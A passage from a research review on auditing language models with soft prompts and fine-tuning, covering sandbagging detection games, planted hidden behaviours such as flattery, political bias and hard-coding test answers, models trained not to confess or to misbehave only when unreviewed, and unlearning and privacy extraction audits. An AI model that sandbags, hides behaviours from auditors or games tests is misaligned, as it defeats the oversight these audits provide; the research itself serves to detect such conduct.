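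In the first phase, the blue team could prompt the models, read transcripts and examine activations, but were not allowed to train the models or use gradients. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and judged only Cedar fit for deployment. Cedar was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that the red team had trained to imitate an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

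Typed prompts badly misled the auditors, who expected the right encouragement to improve a sandbagging model much more than a harmless one. Harmless models often improved as much or more, sometimes after irrelevant prompts such as Bible verses, and different models responded to different prompts. Soft prompts raise the same problem. If a Bible verse can raise a harmless model's score, an input trained to raise it surely can too, so the auditor needs to know how much such an input would improve a harmless model.

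In the second phase, the blue team could train the weights. They fine-tuned each model they had time for on a single correct answer, and Cedar's scores rose sharply. Their confidence that Cedar was sandbagging went from 25% to 96%. They still got only two of the five models right, partly because they ran out of time. Later analysis showed that the same method would have exposed the other sandbagger, Oak, which underperformed only on computer security exercises.

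Training a model's weights can also raise its score by more than unlocking it would, as happened with Oak. Oak scored 13 percentage points higher on those exercises with its password, but about 35 points higher after fine-tuning on one demonstration. Some of that improvement must have come from something other than removing the lock. One harmless model gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the harmless reference model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. For each model, the blue team had picked the point in training with the highest test score, which would tend to inflate all these figures.

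None of the techniques on the game's list trained an input. The first phase excluded soft prompts because they need gradients, and in the second the blue team fine-tuned the models without trying soft prompts. The game therefore did not test whether a soft prompt would have raised Cedar's scores as fine-tuning did, while raising those of the harmless models less, which would be the most useful comparison here.

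#### Trained text against trained weights

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared trained inputs with trained weights, although most of their inputs were text. They used eight methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in a Llama model with 8 billion weights. They tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of text prompt, including two whose words were chosen using the gradient, and six kinds of tampering, which change embeddings, activations or weights. Each attack had to work across many questions at once, so that it couldn't succeed by giving the model the answer to one question.

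The original model answered 70% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. After suppression, its accuracy fell to between 24% and 32%, about the level of guessing. The best text prompts raised it to between 27% and 39%, depending on the suppression method. The best tampering raised it to between 57% and 71% for seven of the eight methods. For the eighth, accuracy reached only 36%, but that model had trouble producing fluent text.

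An auditor who had relied on text would have wrongly reported most of these models as nearly clean. Fine-tuning was especially effective, and Che and colleagues found that it could undo the best suppression methods within 16 steps. Some of the recovered score might be new learning, since part of the fine-tuning used biology papers, but 16 steps is not much time to learn a subject. On the original model, text did slightly better than tampering, at 75% against 71%, so text searches could work, but they failed on models that somebody had altered to resist.

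Che and colleagues count changes to the embeddings, which include soft prompts, as tampering, even though the rest of the model stays the same. When they looked for patterns across all the attacks, the two that fine-tuned on relevant material differed from all the others, including embedding changes. This suggests that a soft prompt can't substitute for fine-tuning. But the success of embedding changes correlated with the success of the best text prompts, so an auditor might use soft prompts to roughly predict what determined users could achieve with text alone.

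### Looking for a behaviour without knowing what it is

The researchers in all these experiments knew which ability to look for, but an auditor checking a new model for unwanted behaviour often doesn't. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models for this kind of search. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. The main set consists of versions of a 70-billion-weight Llama model, fine-tuned in two ways to have the behaviour and in two ways not to admit to it.

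The investigator was an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which worked with a different set of tools each time and could make ten guesses at the end. With ordinary chat alone, it named the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied text openings, which the model under investigation then continued outside the usual chat format. The next two tools, at 53.2% and 51.6%, were also black-box and used a second model to produce variety.

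White-box tools, which read or change activations, helped mainly on the easier models. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the tougher training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Two problems were that the investigator wasted time on false leads and missed good ones. For example, in a model that cheats on programming tests by hard-coding the answers, one tool pointed to features for the format of programming contest problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

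None of the 13 tool set-ups in *AuditBench* trained an input, so its results don't show whether black-box tools are better than soft prompts. It isn't clear that soft prompts would have helped much, because training one requires a target, and finding the target was the hard part. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking a guess is easier than coming up with the right one. A soft prompt might help with the checking, for instance by showing that it takes two trained vectors to produce a suspected behaviour in the audited model and twenty in a comparison model.

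#### A rival that changes the weights

Kane and colleagues limit fine-tuning by varying the share of a model's weights that training may change, a counterpart to Nordby's count of vectors. They planted behaviours in five models, which misbehaved only when the instructions indicated that nobody would review the answers. Ten attacks with typed text, such as starting the model's answer for it or asking it to play a character, drew out the behaviour no more often from these models than from the controls. Limited fine-tuning distinguished all five models from their paired controls, and the auditor didn't need to know about the review condition.

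Kane and colleagues also tested seven smaller models from *AuditBench*, all given the tougher training against confessing. On the large models trained in the corresponding way, no tool in the original benchmark had beaten plain chat by more than about two points. Limited fine-tuning distinguished all seven smaller models from the unaltered model, most clearly when it changed 10–20% of the numbers. The examples didn't have to match a model's behaviour exactly. For a model sceptical of AI legislation, they used answers that dismissed internal safety checks and called for rapid deployment.

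This result is impressive, but the task was easier than the investigator's. Kane and colleagues started with examples close to the right behaviour, and they chose the seven models because each showed its behaviour clearly. They report no rates of false alarms or misses. Their method also doesn't identify what triggers the behaviour, so it can support a suspicion but doesn't produce a case that a developer could reproduce.

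Soft prompts need the same kind of examples as limited fine-tuning but would leave the deployed model unchanged. A fair comparison of the two methods would be simple to set up. One could train soft prompts of one, four and sixteen vectors on Kane and colleagues' examples, for each model and its control, and check whether the gap between model and control is as wide as with limited fine-tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues and Taylor and colleagues have both released their test models, so anyone with enough computing power could run the comparison on them.

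### Released models with nothing planted

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces in a model, while behaviour learned over the whole of training may be more spread out. Finding a behaviour that nobody planted deliberately would be more convincing than finding a planted one.

Kane and colleagues also have some evidence of this kind from Google's Gemma 3 27B, which tends to produce expressions of distress after several rounds of conversation. Changing 15–25% of the numbers in an adapter brought out this behaviour about as strongly as changing all of them, while two comparison models stayed well below the level that full fine-tuning could produce in them. This result and the one on invented code runs both come from openly released models that people use, but both involved changing the model.

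For soft prompts, the best evidence on released models with no planted behaviour is about social bias. *Using Soft-Prompt Tuning to Evaluate Bias in Large Language Models* (Tian, Emerson and colleagues, 2023) studied eight models from the OPT and LLaMA families, with 125 million to 13 billion weights. The researchers trained eight vectors to make each model label sentences as positive, neutral or negative. They then tested each model on sentences that differed only in the group they mentioned, such as "I identify as ___", which is neutral whatever word goes in the blank.

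Their measure is the gap between one group's error rate and the average over groups:

d(X) = M(X) − M̄

M(X) is the model's error rate for group X, such as the share of neutral or positive sentences that it labels negative. M̄ is the average of M(X) over all the groups compared. If the rate is 12% for sentences about gay people and 8% on average, the gap is 4 percentage points.

Sentences about gay people received wrong negative labels more often than average in nearly all the models. The number of models with a significant gap in that direction, minus the number with a significant gap in the other, was 7 out of 8 when the auditor trained the vectors on one set of labelled texts and 5 out of 8 with another set. The results for age were less stable. For old people, the difference was 2 with the first set and −1 with the second, so the apparent direction of the bias depended on the texts used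 to train the vectors.

That weakens one of the arguments for the method. Tian and colleagues say that soft prompts avoid the human bias that can enter when somebody writes a prompt by hand. The choice of typed prompt does matter. Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2024), in *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, found that changing it could even change which of several models came out as more biased. But people also wrote and labelled the texts used to train soft prompts, and a soft prompt can pick up their prejudices along with the task. Hida and colleagues' advice to test with a variety of prompts therefore applies to soft prompts too, with variety in both the training texts and the random starts. Tian and colleagues partly did this. They used two sets of texts and trained 15 soft prompts for each model and set, though they kept only the five most accurate.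 The finding about gay people held up across both sets and most of the models, which makes it much more believable than the one about age.

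## Can trained inputs show that a model still holds memorised or deleted data?

Sometimes an auditor has to look for particular text in a model rather than an ability. Someone may want to know whether a chatbot has memorised their phone number. A publisher may ask the same about a novel, and a regulator may doubt a company's claim that it removed somebody's records. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand erasure in certain circumstances, but it doesn't define how to test a trained model for remaining data, as Gulati and Wunder (2026) note in *Deletion You Can Check*.

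Deleting a record from a company's files doesn't change a model already trained on it. The company can retrain the model without the record, which is often too expensive, or try unlearning, usually a short round of extra training meant to leave the model as if it had never trained on the record. The simplest method, gradient ascent, raises the loss on the record instead of lowering it. The natural comparison for an unlearned model is one retrained without the record. Even the retrained model may produce some of the deleted facts by guessing, so the unlearned model only has to produce them no more often than the retrained one does.

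### Harry Potter after unlearning

The best-known positive result concerns a 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 that Eldan and Russinovich had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) tested it with 55 questions, such as the name of Harry's godfather. The ordinary Llama 2 answered 19 correctly (34.5%), and the unlearned version answered two correctly (3.6%).

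Schwinn and colleagues then trained vectors to append to each question. The training target was an affirmative opening that led up to the answer without containing it. With one or five vectors, trained on all the questions at once, the unlearned model answered 30.9% correctly. Accuracy fell to 25.5% with twenty shared vectors, and was at most 25.5% with separate vectors for each question. They attribute the drop to overfitting, in which the vectors fit the opening too closely and spoil the text that follows it.

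Nothing in this training pointed towards "Sirius Black", so the vectors are very unlikely to have supplied the name. In another test, with vectors trained on a quarter of the questions, the model answered 12 of the remaining 42 correctly (28.6%).

The scoring was lenient, though. The researchers checked the output repeatedly during training and counted a question as answered if the right answer appeared at least once. They also read answers from the model's intermediate layers, which requires access to activations. With the normal output alone, the score on the unseen questions was 23.8%. The ordinary Llama 2, by contrast, had only one try per question. When Schwinn and colleagues drew 100 varied answers to each question from the unlearned model, without any trained input, it got 27.8% right.

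The model still held the Harry Potter knowledge, but asking a hundred times without trained vectors also recovered most of it. Combining the two techniques reached 38.2%, more than repeated asking alone.

Schwinn and colleagues ran a second test on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on the questions and answers, make it unlearn some of them and check what remains. In this test, the inputs were trained only to make the model say "Sure, the answer is". The results were scored with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. For two unlearning methods, the score rose from 0.28 and 0.26 to between 0.49 and 0.54. On questions not used to train the inputs, it rose as high as 0.52.

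This result is harder to interpret than the Harry Potter one. A fluent sentence that repeats words from the question and invents the rest also scores on ROUGE-1, so some of the rise may come from the form of the answers. Because the questions are about fictional authors, Schwinn and colleagues could have measured how much by training the same vectors on a Llama 2 that had never seen these authors, but they report no such control.

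### Text and personal data that nobody deleted

Auditors can also use this technique to look for memorised text that nobody has tried to remove. In a preliminary experiment, Schwinn and colleagues trained one soft prompt on 527 pairs of sentences from the first Harry Potter book, to make Llama 3 8B continue the first sentence of each pair with the second. On 100 other pairs, the soft prompt doubled the word overlap with the real continuation, from 0.11 to 0.22. But because the training targets were real sentences from the book, the soft prompt could also have encoded its names and style, which would raise the overlap even on pages the model hadn't memorised. To check for this, an auditor would want to repeat the test with a similar novel written after the model's training ended.

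Kim and colleagues applied soft prompts to personal data in ProPILE (2023). According to the survey *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* (2024), this tool prompts a model with some details about a person and measures the probability the model assigns to the correct value of another, such as a phone number. The survey reports tests on OPT-1.3B, an open model from Meta. In the soft-prompt version, the auditor trains vectors on the details of a few people whose data is known to be in the training set, then uses those vectors to test for other people's data.

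Nakka, Frikha and colleagues (2024) examined this attack in *PII-Scope*, alongside several that use typed prompts, mainly on email addresses from the energy company Enron's archive. They noticed that the usual test set was flawed because its 3,333 people shared only 404 email domains, and the 30 most common domains covered almost 45% of the people. A soft prompt trained on some of these people can learn the domains of the others, and the part before the @ sign tends to follow a few simple patterns. They therefore kept one person per domain. After removing unclear names, they had 372 people, 64 for the attacker to learn from and 308 for the test.

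They also found that repeated and varied queries could extract up to five times as many details as a single query. A test with one query per person therefore underestimates the leak. More attempts also produce more lucky guesses, particularly for email addresses built from a person's name. An auditor can estimate how many by running the attack on people whose addresses were never in the training data.

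Other researchers have used trained inputs to measure memorisation itself. Nakka and colleagues mention two studies from 2023 that used soft prompts to control how much memorised text a model gives out. A different measure, which Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses ordinary tokens. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, give it as:

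ACR(M, y) = |y| / |x*|

The adversarial compression ratio (ACR) is the length of a passage divided by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it exactly, with both counted in tokens. If a five-token prompt produces a 50-token passage, the ratio is 10, and the prompt is much too short to spell out the passage. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the ratio for Harry Potter material was the same after Eldan and Russinovich's unlearning as before. An auditor can't count soft-prompt vectors in place of tokens, because a single vector can hold far more information than a token.

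### Answers from a model that never had them

Schwinn and colleagues had kept the answers out of the training, but Chen and colleagues trained vectors towards the answer itself. They reasoned that successful unlearning should increase the number of vectors an auditor needs to extract the answer. They tested this on TOFU with Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using a separate soft prompt for each answer.

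The tests covered seven unlearning methods. Four were gradient ascent, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the data to be kept, training the model to refuse, and knowledge distillation, in which a model learns from another model's probabilities. The other three used negative preference optimisation, which treats the deleted answer as one to avoid, either alone or with an extra term to protect the rest of the model's knowledge.

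| Model | Vectors needed, Llama 2 | Vectors needed, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Fine-tuned on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Fine-tuned, then unlearned (seven methods) | 3.06 to 3.40 | 3.11 to 3.33 |

The first row gives the strongest reason not to treat these answers as proof of failed deletion. Llama 2 came out before TOFU existed, so it couldn't have known anything about TOFU's invented authors, yet three vectors were enough to make it answer questions about them. With Llama 3, the model that hadn't been fine-tuned was even slightly easier to get answers from than the fine-tuned one.

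When testing strings of random characters, Chen and colleagues left the question out of the input. With a single vector, the model could produce 150 characters, and with ten it could produce more than 400. The researchers stopped there for lack of computing power, so the limit may be much higher. Such a string was almost certainly not in the training data. The model also couldn't have worked out the rest from the beginning, since each character is independent of the ones before it, so the information must have come from the vectors.

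Chen and colleagues' Harry Potter test is weaker because it compares two different models. It required between 4.12 and 6.50 vectors for Eldan and Russinovich's unlearned Llama 2, depending on the formatting around the question, and 5.61 for an ordinary Llama 3. The right control would have been the original Llama 2, but they left it out because they had used it to write some of the test items. They also found that, in chat format, paraphrasing the questions by hand was enough to recover everything from the unlearned model. This agrees with Schwinn and colleagues' result from repeated sampling, and suggests that this model is a poor test for any sophisticated method.

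### Does the rebuttal depend on its statistics?

Chen and colleagues compared the models in pairs with Welch's t-test, which checks whether two averages differ. On TOFU, none of the differences was statistically significant. The smallest p-value was 0.509, from comparing Llama 2 fine-tuned on TOFU (2.95 vectors) with the version trained to refuse (3.40).

A failure to find a difference doesn't show that the models are equally hard to get answers from. The standard deviations were between about 3 and 4, as large as the averages. The p-value of 0.509 implies a standard error of about 0.68 vectors for the difference, and a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.9 to 1.8. The data therefore can't rule out that unlearning raised the number of vectors by more than half. To argue for equality, Chen and colleagues would have had to decide in advance how small a difference counts as none and then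 show that the whole interval lies within that limit.

Doubling the number of vectors after each failure adds to the noise, because a few prompts that fail repeatedly can dominate an average. In the Harry Potter test, leaving out three such prompts lowered the average for the chat format from 4.12 to 1.61.

So a more careful count might still detect some effect of unlearning. But the main objection doesn't depend on a significance test, because the untrained Llama 2 produced the answers and single vectors produced random strings.

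Chen and colleagues softened their claims between the preprint and the version published at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. They wrote in the preprint's abstract that soft prompts "are an inadequate tool" for auditing unlearning. In the published abstract, they changed "are" to "can be", restricted the finding to "a strong auditor setting" and concluded that auditors must use the method carefully. The softer published claim seems about right.

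To get some information from the vectors, they also trained a classifier on the prompts that had worked with a single vector, to distinguish those made for the untrained model from those made for the fine-tuned one. It learned to separate the two groups but couldn't decisively assign the vectors from unlearned models to either. A classifier trained on more data may do better.

### Which audits survive?

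The woman with the phone number is in the position that Chen and colleagues describe. She knows the number, and an auditor who trains a soft prompt to make the model produce it will succeed whether or not it was in the training data. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning research, accepts this point and says that the trained vectors inject the knowledge.

Some researchers still use a similar design with text. *BLADE* (2026) proposes an unlearning method and tests it by searching for 20 tokens that push the model towards the correct TOFU answer. Chen and colleagues think trained text might suit audits better because it is weaker at forcing an answer. A failed search is weak evidence that the unlearning worked. If the search succeeds, the developer can still object that the text supplied the answer, unless the same search fails on a model that never had the data.

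The Harry Potter result of Schwinn and colleagues mostly holds, because their vectors were trained only to make the model begin "Sure, the answer is", and that training gives the vectors no information about the answer. Chen and colleagues built their auditor on this earlier attack but changed the training target from an affirmative opening to the answer itself.

An auditor can also train prompts on some records and test them on others, as in ProPILE. The vectors are then trained on real answers, but only about other people. Feng and colleagues found a problem with this design. They wrote multiple-choice questions about the made-up authors in TOFU and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model older than the benchmark, on the questions about some of these authors. Its accuracy on questions about the other authors rose significantly, although it had never been trained on them. The biographies evidently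 have regularities that help a model guess. Feng and colleagues changed the weights, but a soft prompt could learn the same regularities.

They also argue that trained text can carry answers to questions outside its training set. They overfitted a small Llama model on a test about hazardous biology, then trained a text prefix against this copy, using seven questions. Putting the prefix before the questions raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that prompts can inject knowledge about the deleted material.

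The prefix may instead have made the model better at multiple choice, so the higher score doesn't establish that the model had kept the deleted facts. In another of the researchers' tests, a prefix of this kind gave 53.9% accuracy when they scored only the letter to which the model gave the highest probability, but 26.3% when the model had to write out its answer. Training a second prefix against the ordinary model with the same seven questions would help to distinguish the two explanations.

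### Random facts

An auditor can avoid TOFU's regularities by testing with facts that nobody can guess. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented 400 people with random birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers. They trained a model to memorise these details, then applied five unlearning methods to some of them.

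One audit recovered deleted postcodes without training an input. Unlearning often works by pushing the right answer down to a very low probability, so the auditors asked the model for a postcode, considered only letters and digits, and picked the least likely one at each step. When the postcodes had been deleted with one variant of gradient ascent, this recovered up to 97% of them, although the model produced nonsense when asked directly. A Canadian postcode of three letters and three digits has about 17.6 million possible values, so luck is an implausible explanation. The selection rule contains no postcode, so the developer can't claim that the auditors supplied the answers.

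This test depends on how the developer unlearned the data, and it would fail if the method left the right answer in the middle of the ranking. But it needs only the token probabilities, including those of very unlikely tokens, so an auditor should probably try it before training any vectors.

The same data would allow a fair test of soft prompts. An auditor could train one soft prompt on the postcodes of half the deleted people and test it on the other half, both in the unlearned model and in a control model that never saw any of the postcodes. With random postcodes, the training half would contain no information about the test half. If the prompt recovered the unseen postcodes from the unlearned model but not from the control, the deletion would have failed. None of the studies discussed here ran this experiment.

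### Comparing with a retrained model

Some recent audits include a model retrained without the deleted data, and their results show that a test without one can mislead. *Nullify* (2026), which proposes unlearning by steering activations, used about 11,200 text prompts of six kinds to try to extract deleted answers. Averaged over the six kinds, the original model answered correctly 39.1% of the time and the retrained model 9.5%. On fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice prompts, the retrained model answered correctly 21.0% of the time. An auditor without the retrained model might have reported correct answers at these rates as leaks.

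The steered model also averaged 9.5%, as a perfectly unlearned model would, but only because two opposite deviations from the retrained model nearly cancelled out. When the attacker supplied a prefix, the steered model gave the answer 22.2% of the time, compared with 8.7% for the retrained model. On fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice prompts, it gave the answer only 3.0% of the time, far less often than the retrained model.

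Gulati and Wunder used retrained models to check a common deletion audit, which tests whether a model's loss still distinguishes the deleted records from records it never trained on. The usual measure, AUC, is 0.5 when the loss doesn't separate the two groups, and many auditors read that as successful deletion. Gulati and Wunder fine-tuned two small models on 1,000 records each, then repeated the fine-tuning with 200 of those records left out. Because the retrained models were not fine-tuned on those 200, a sound test should have given an AUC of about 0.5.

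In the worst of four combinations of model and data, it gave 0.122. In another it gave 0.257, probably because the comparison books came from a different pool than the deleted ones. When the researchers took comparison books from the same pool, it gave 0.523. An auditor using the original comparison books would have wrongly accused a company that had done what it promised. On a combination that passed the check, Gulati and Wunder tested three approximate unlearning methods, and no setting they tried removed the traces without doing too much damage to the rest of the model.

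The check would also work for soft prompts. An auditor could train the same vectors against the unlearned model and the retrained one, and trust the method only if it finds nothing in the retrained one. This requires a developer willing to retrain, at least on a small scale.

### When the developer supplies the evidence

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, want the developer to provide evidence of deletion. For each answer, the developer takes the log-probability of each token under the original model, subtracts its log-probability under the unlearned model and averages the differences. If unlearning has worked selectively, this gap should be large for the deleted data and close to zero for everything else. The gap was clear for most of the eleven unlearning methods tested, but no method combined a clear gap with good results on forgetting, keeping other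 knowledge and hiding that a deletion had taken place.

When a method leaves no clear gap, they train the unlearned model until one appears. This training raises the gap to at least 6 for deleted answers, which makes each token about 400 times less likely on average. This undermines the gap as evidence, because a developer can train a model to score well on the audit without removing anything from it. Hu and colleagues recovered the postcodes from models in which the right answers had become extremely unlikely.

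The second part of the method is more worrying for an auditor. To keep the answers fluent, the deployed system drafts them with the original model, which has unlearned nothing, and uses the unlearned model only to help decide which drafts to reject. Hu and colleagues point out that when a developer changes only how a system chooses its output, the original model still holds the data, and anyone with access to that model can extract it. An auditor of such a system has to ask which models it contains and train the input on the one that writes the drafts.

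## How far can a positive or a negative result be trusted?

Suppose the auditor in the power station case writes 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions about attacks on control systems and trains a single vector until the model answers nearly all of them correctly. The model may already have contained knowledge of the subject, or the training may have stored the correct answers in the vector.

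The answer key for 1,000 four-option training questions takes 2,000 bits, because each answer takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has a nominal capacity of 65,536 bits, enough to store the key 32 times. Success on the training questions therefore proves nothing about the model.

### How much a vector can hold in practice

Nominal storage overstates the danger, because a stored bit matters only if the model turns it into output. Changing the last digit of one number usually leaves the output unchanged, and training also has to find the right vector. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured the usable storage in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. They trained one vector at a time to make a fixed model reproduce a passage, and tried increasingly long passages until the model got fewer than 99% of the tokens right. With Llama-3.1-8B, whose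 embeddings have 4,096 numbers, they reached 1,568 tokens of text from published books.

The model can guess part of any English passage without help, so this count mixes what the vector holds with what the model knows. Kuratov and colleagues separate the two with the information gain:

C = H(text) − H(text | vector)

H(text) adds up −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to each token of the passage. H(text | vector) is the same sum when the vector is placed before the passage. For the books, the gain was about 4,866 bits. For strings of random words, the vector could carry only 792 tokens, but the gain was nearly the same, at 4,541 bits. So about 7% of the nominal storage was usable in this model, whatever the text. Stories that appeared online after the model's release gave a similar figure, so the model's memory of the books can't explain the result.

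These figures are slightly too high, because the model received the correct preceding tokens at every step, so one mistake couldn't cause others. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, also let the model continue from its own output. On the 1,568-token passages, it got 99.96% of the tokens right when given the correct preceding tokens, but only 40% when continuing from its own output. Errors tended to fall on the first tokens, and everything after them went wrong. Tarasov and colleagues then lengthened each passage one token at a time, adding the next token only when the model reproduced everything so far. This gave an average of 1,438 error-free tokens and a gain of about 4,400 bits, so the corrected capacity isn't much lower.

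The 2,000-bit answer key would take up less than half of that. A key is probably harder to store than a passage, though, because the model has to find the entry for each question instead of reciting everything in order. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, proved that this is possible by constructing a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, in which a single vector works as a lookup table with a response for every possible input token. They add that models trained on ordinary text don't behave like this. A real model can probably read fewer separate answers out of a vector than the figures for running text suggest, but the auditor has no measured limit to rely on.

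### Controls for a positive result

Held-out data is the most important control, because a vector can't contain the answers to questions that played no part in its training. Tarasov and colleagues restricted the vectors for 50 passages to a shared set of 256 directions in the embedding space, which they trained on all the passages together. Each vector still carried 742 tokens on average, which suggested that the model uses these directions to store text in general. But the same directions worked poorly for 50 new passages, where the average fell to 8.7 tokens. Held-out data can't be the only control, because it does not rule out general patterns, such as the shared email domains that Nakka and colleagues found.

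Random labels show how much of a training score could be storage. The idea comes from probing, in which researchers train a small classifier on a model's activations to find out whether they contain, for example, each word's part of speech. A powerful classifier might learn the labels by itself. Hewitt and Liang therefore proposed a control task in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), with the same words but random labels. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives their measure as:

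selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The auditor can shuffle the answer key and train a new vector with the same settings. If the new vector also reaches 95% on the training questions, the original 95% can't be used as evidence. On held-out questions, the new vector should score about 25%. A clearly higher score would suggest a mistake in the procedure, such as a test set in which one option is right too often.

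A single shuffle may give a misleading result by chance. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used ten shuffles and three separately trained copies of each model. On a task where guessing gives 50% accuracy, average accuracy with shuffled labels stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, compared with at least 99.97% for the real labels.

In Hewitt and Liang's version of this control, each word keeps one random label, so "love" is always a noun or always a verb, whatever the sentence. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this tests pure memorising and doesn't look much like language. Shuffled exam answers have the same weakness, because the real key may contain regularities, such as longer options usually being correct, which a vector can store in less space than a random key. A low score on the shuffled key therefore doesn't guarantee that the vector contributed nothing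 to the score on the real key.

*Probing via Prompting* compared three probing methods and found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially with all of them when a copy with random weights replaced GPT-2. So a good language model seems to help a probe memorise arbitrary labels, a difficulty that matters more for soft prompts. Consistent with this, Kuratov and colleagues found that a vector for random words held about 2,265 bits in Llama-3.2-1B but 1,108 in the older Pythia-1.4B, although both vectors have the same nominal storage.

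This limits what an untrained network can do as a control. It is good at exposing tasks that almost any network can do with the right input. Genewein and colleagues found a soft prompt that made an untrained transformer predict coins of unknown bias almost as well as possible, which requires some way of keeping count. Its predictions became much worse on sequences longer than the 50 flips used to train the prompt. On the simpler task of predicting one particular coin, trained networks with soft prompts remained good up to 200 flips. An auditor can therefore learn something from tests longer than the training examples. But an untrained network may fail to give the right exam answers because it is worse at reading them out of the vector. To rule out that the answers are stored in the vector, the auditor needs a reference model that is about as good at language as the audited model but lacks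 the ability in question.

Training from several random starts shows how much a result depends on luck. Genewein and colleagues trained each prompt ten times and reported the median and quartiles rather than the best result. Repeated training also guards against reading too much into one vector. Tarasov and colleagues found that even from the same start, different learning rates produced equally good vectors that were nearly at right angles to each other.

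Finally, the auditor should set the maximum number of vectors in advance. Kuratov and colleagues found that the number of tokens the vectors could store grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, up to 7,168 tokens in 16 vectors for Llama-3.2-1B. An auditor who adds vectors after every failure, as Chen and colleagues did, also increases the amount of answer text the vectors can store.

With a fixed limit, the auditor can estimate how many answers would be too many to store. At roughly 4,900 bits per vector, one vector in Llama-3.1-8B could hold at most about 2,450 answers to four-way questions, and ten could hold 24,500. In the smallest Pythia model that Kuratov and colleagues tested, one vector held about 400 bits, or 200 answers. A prompt that fits far more random-looking answers than this must be drawing on information already in the model. The auditor should leave a wide margin,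 because better training methods can store more in a vector than earlier ones did.

A trained prompt that damages a model's other abilities does not necessarily store answers, because a prompt that merely selects an ability the model already has can do the same damage. Tarasov and colleagues tested their text-storing vectors on HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8% with the vector in front, even though the original text was still there. On a test where the model had to write out its answers, accuracy fell almost to zero, while a random vector did little harm. But when Petrov and colleagues trained a prefix to pick one of four tasks that a small model had learned, the model's accuracy on the other three also fell almost to zero.

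### Why a search can miss what is there

The same training procedure can work on one model and fail on another. Tarasov and colleagues trained vectors to reproduce the short HellaSwag texts token by token, and got a perfect copy of over 95% of them in three models. In Google's Gemma 3 4B, they got none. On longer passages from books, they could store an average of 214 tokens in Gemma with ordinary training. When they restricted the vector to 32 trainable directions, the average rose to 697. Gemma's weights were the same both times, so an auditor who had stopped after the first attempt would have mistaken a weakness of the search for a limit of the model. (Nordby's runs on repeating a phrase were unstable in a similar way.)

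A prompt may also have too few vectors. In Kuratov and colleagues' experiments, when a passage was too long for a vector to store, the total loss fell by a roughly constant amount, the vector's capacity, and then stopped falling. An auditor who sees this pattern should try more vectors. Adding vectors also makes it easier to store text in the prompt, so the auditor has to repeat the controls at each prompt length.

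Some components block the gradient. The password locks discussed earlier did this with units that output exactly zero, but any step that makes an all-or-nothing choice can do the same. For example, many large models send each token to only a few of their subnetworks, and the gradient carries no direct information about what the unused ones would have done. If a filter or a second model reads the text in between, the gradient stops there entirely. An auditor who suspects a block can move the vectors at random and check whether the loss changes where the gradient predicts no change. Search methods that need only the loss avoid the problem but require many more runs of the model.

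### What an input cannot do in principle

Better training won't help if no input produces the behaviour. Petrov and colleagues looked for such cases in attention, the mechanism by which each position in a text draws on the others. An attention layer divides each position's attention into shares that add up to one. In prefix-tuning, the trained vectors take a share a for themselves, and each of the other shares shrinks from A to:

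A′ = A × (1 − a)

Suppose the last position in "Dante was born in" gives 0.6 of its attention to "Dante", 0.3 to "born" and 0.1 to the rest. A prefix that takes half of the attention leaves 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. "Dante" still gets twice as much as "born", and no prefix can reverse that order in this layer. A one-vector prefix can only shrink these shares and push the layer's output in a fixed direction that doesn't depend on the text. Fine-tuning can change the order because it changes the parameters that determine the shares.

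Petrov and colleagues trained a small one-layer model to sort ten digits in ascending order, and it got 91% of sequences right. After fine-tuning for descending order, it got 85% right, but with a one-vector prefix instead of fine-tuning, it got none. Another small model was trained on four tasks, including both kinds of sorting, with nothing in the input to indicate which one to do. A prefix could make this model do any one of the four, raising accuracy on that task from about 25% to at least 90%.

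A larger model could also combine skills it had already learned. With a prefix of ten vectors, it learned to sort the digits and then add one to each with 93% accuracy, though it had been trained on the two steps only separately. Its accuracy was 1% on a new task that required counting how often each digit occurred. Petrov and colleagues conclude that prefixes can bring out or combine existing skills but cannot teach completely new ones.

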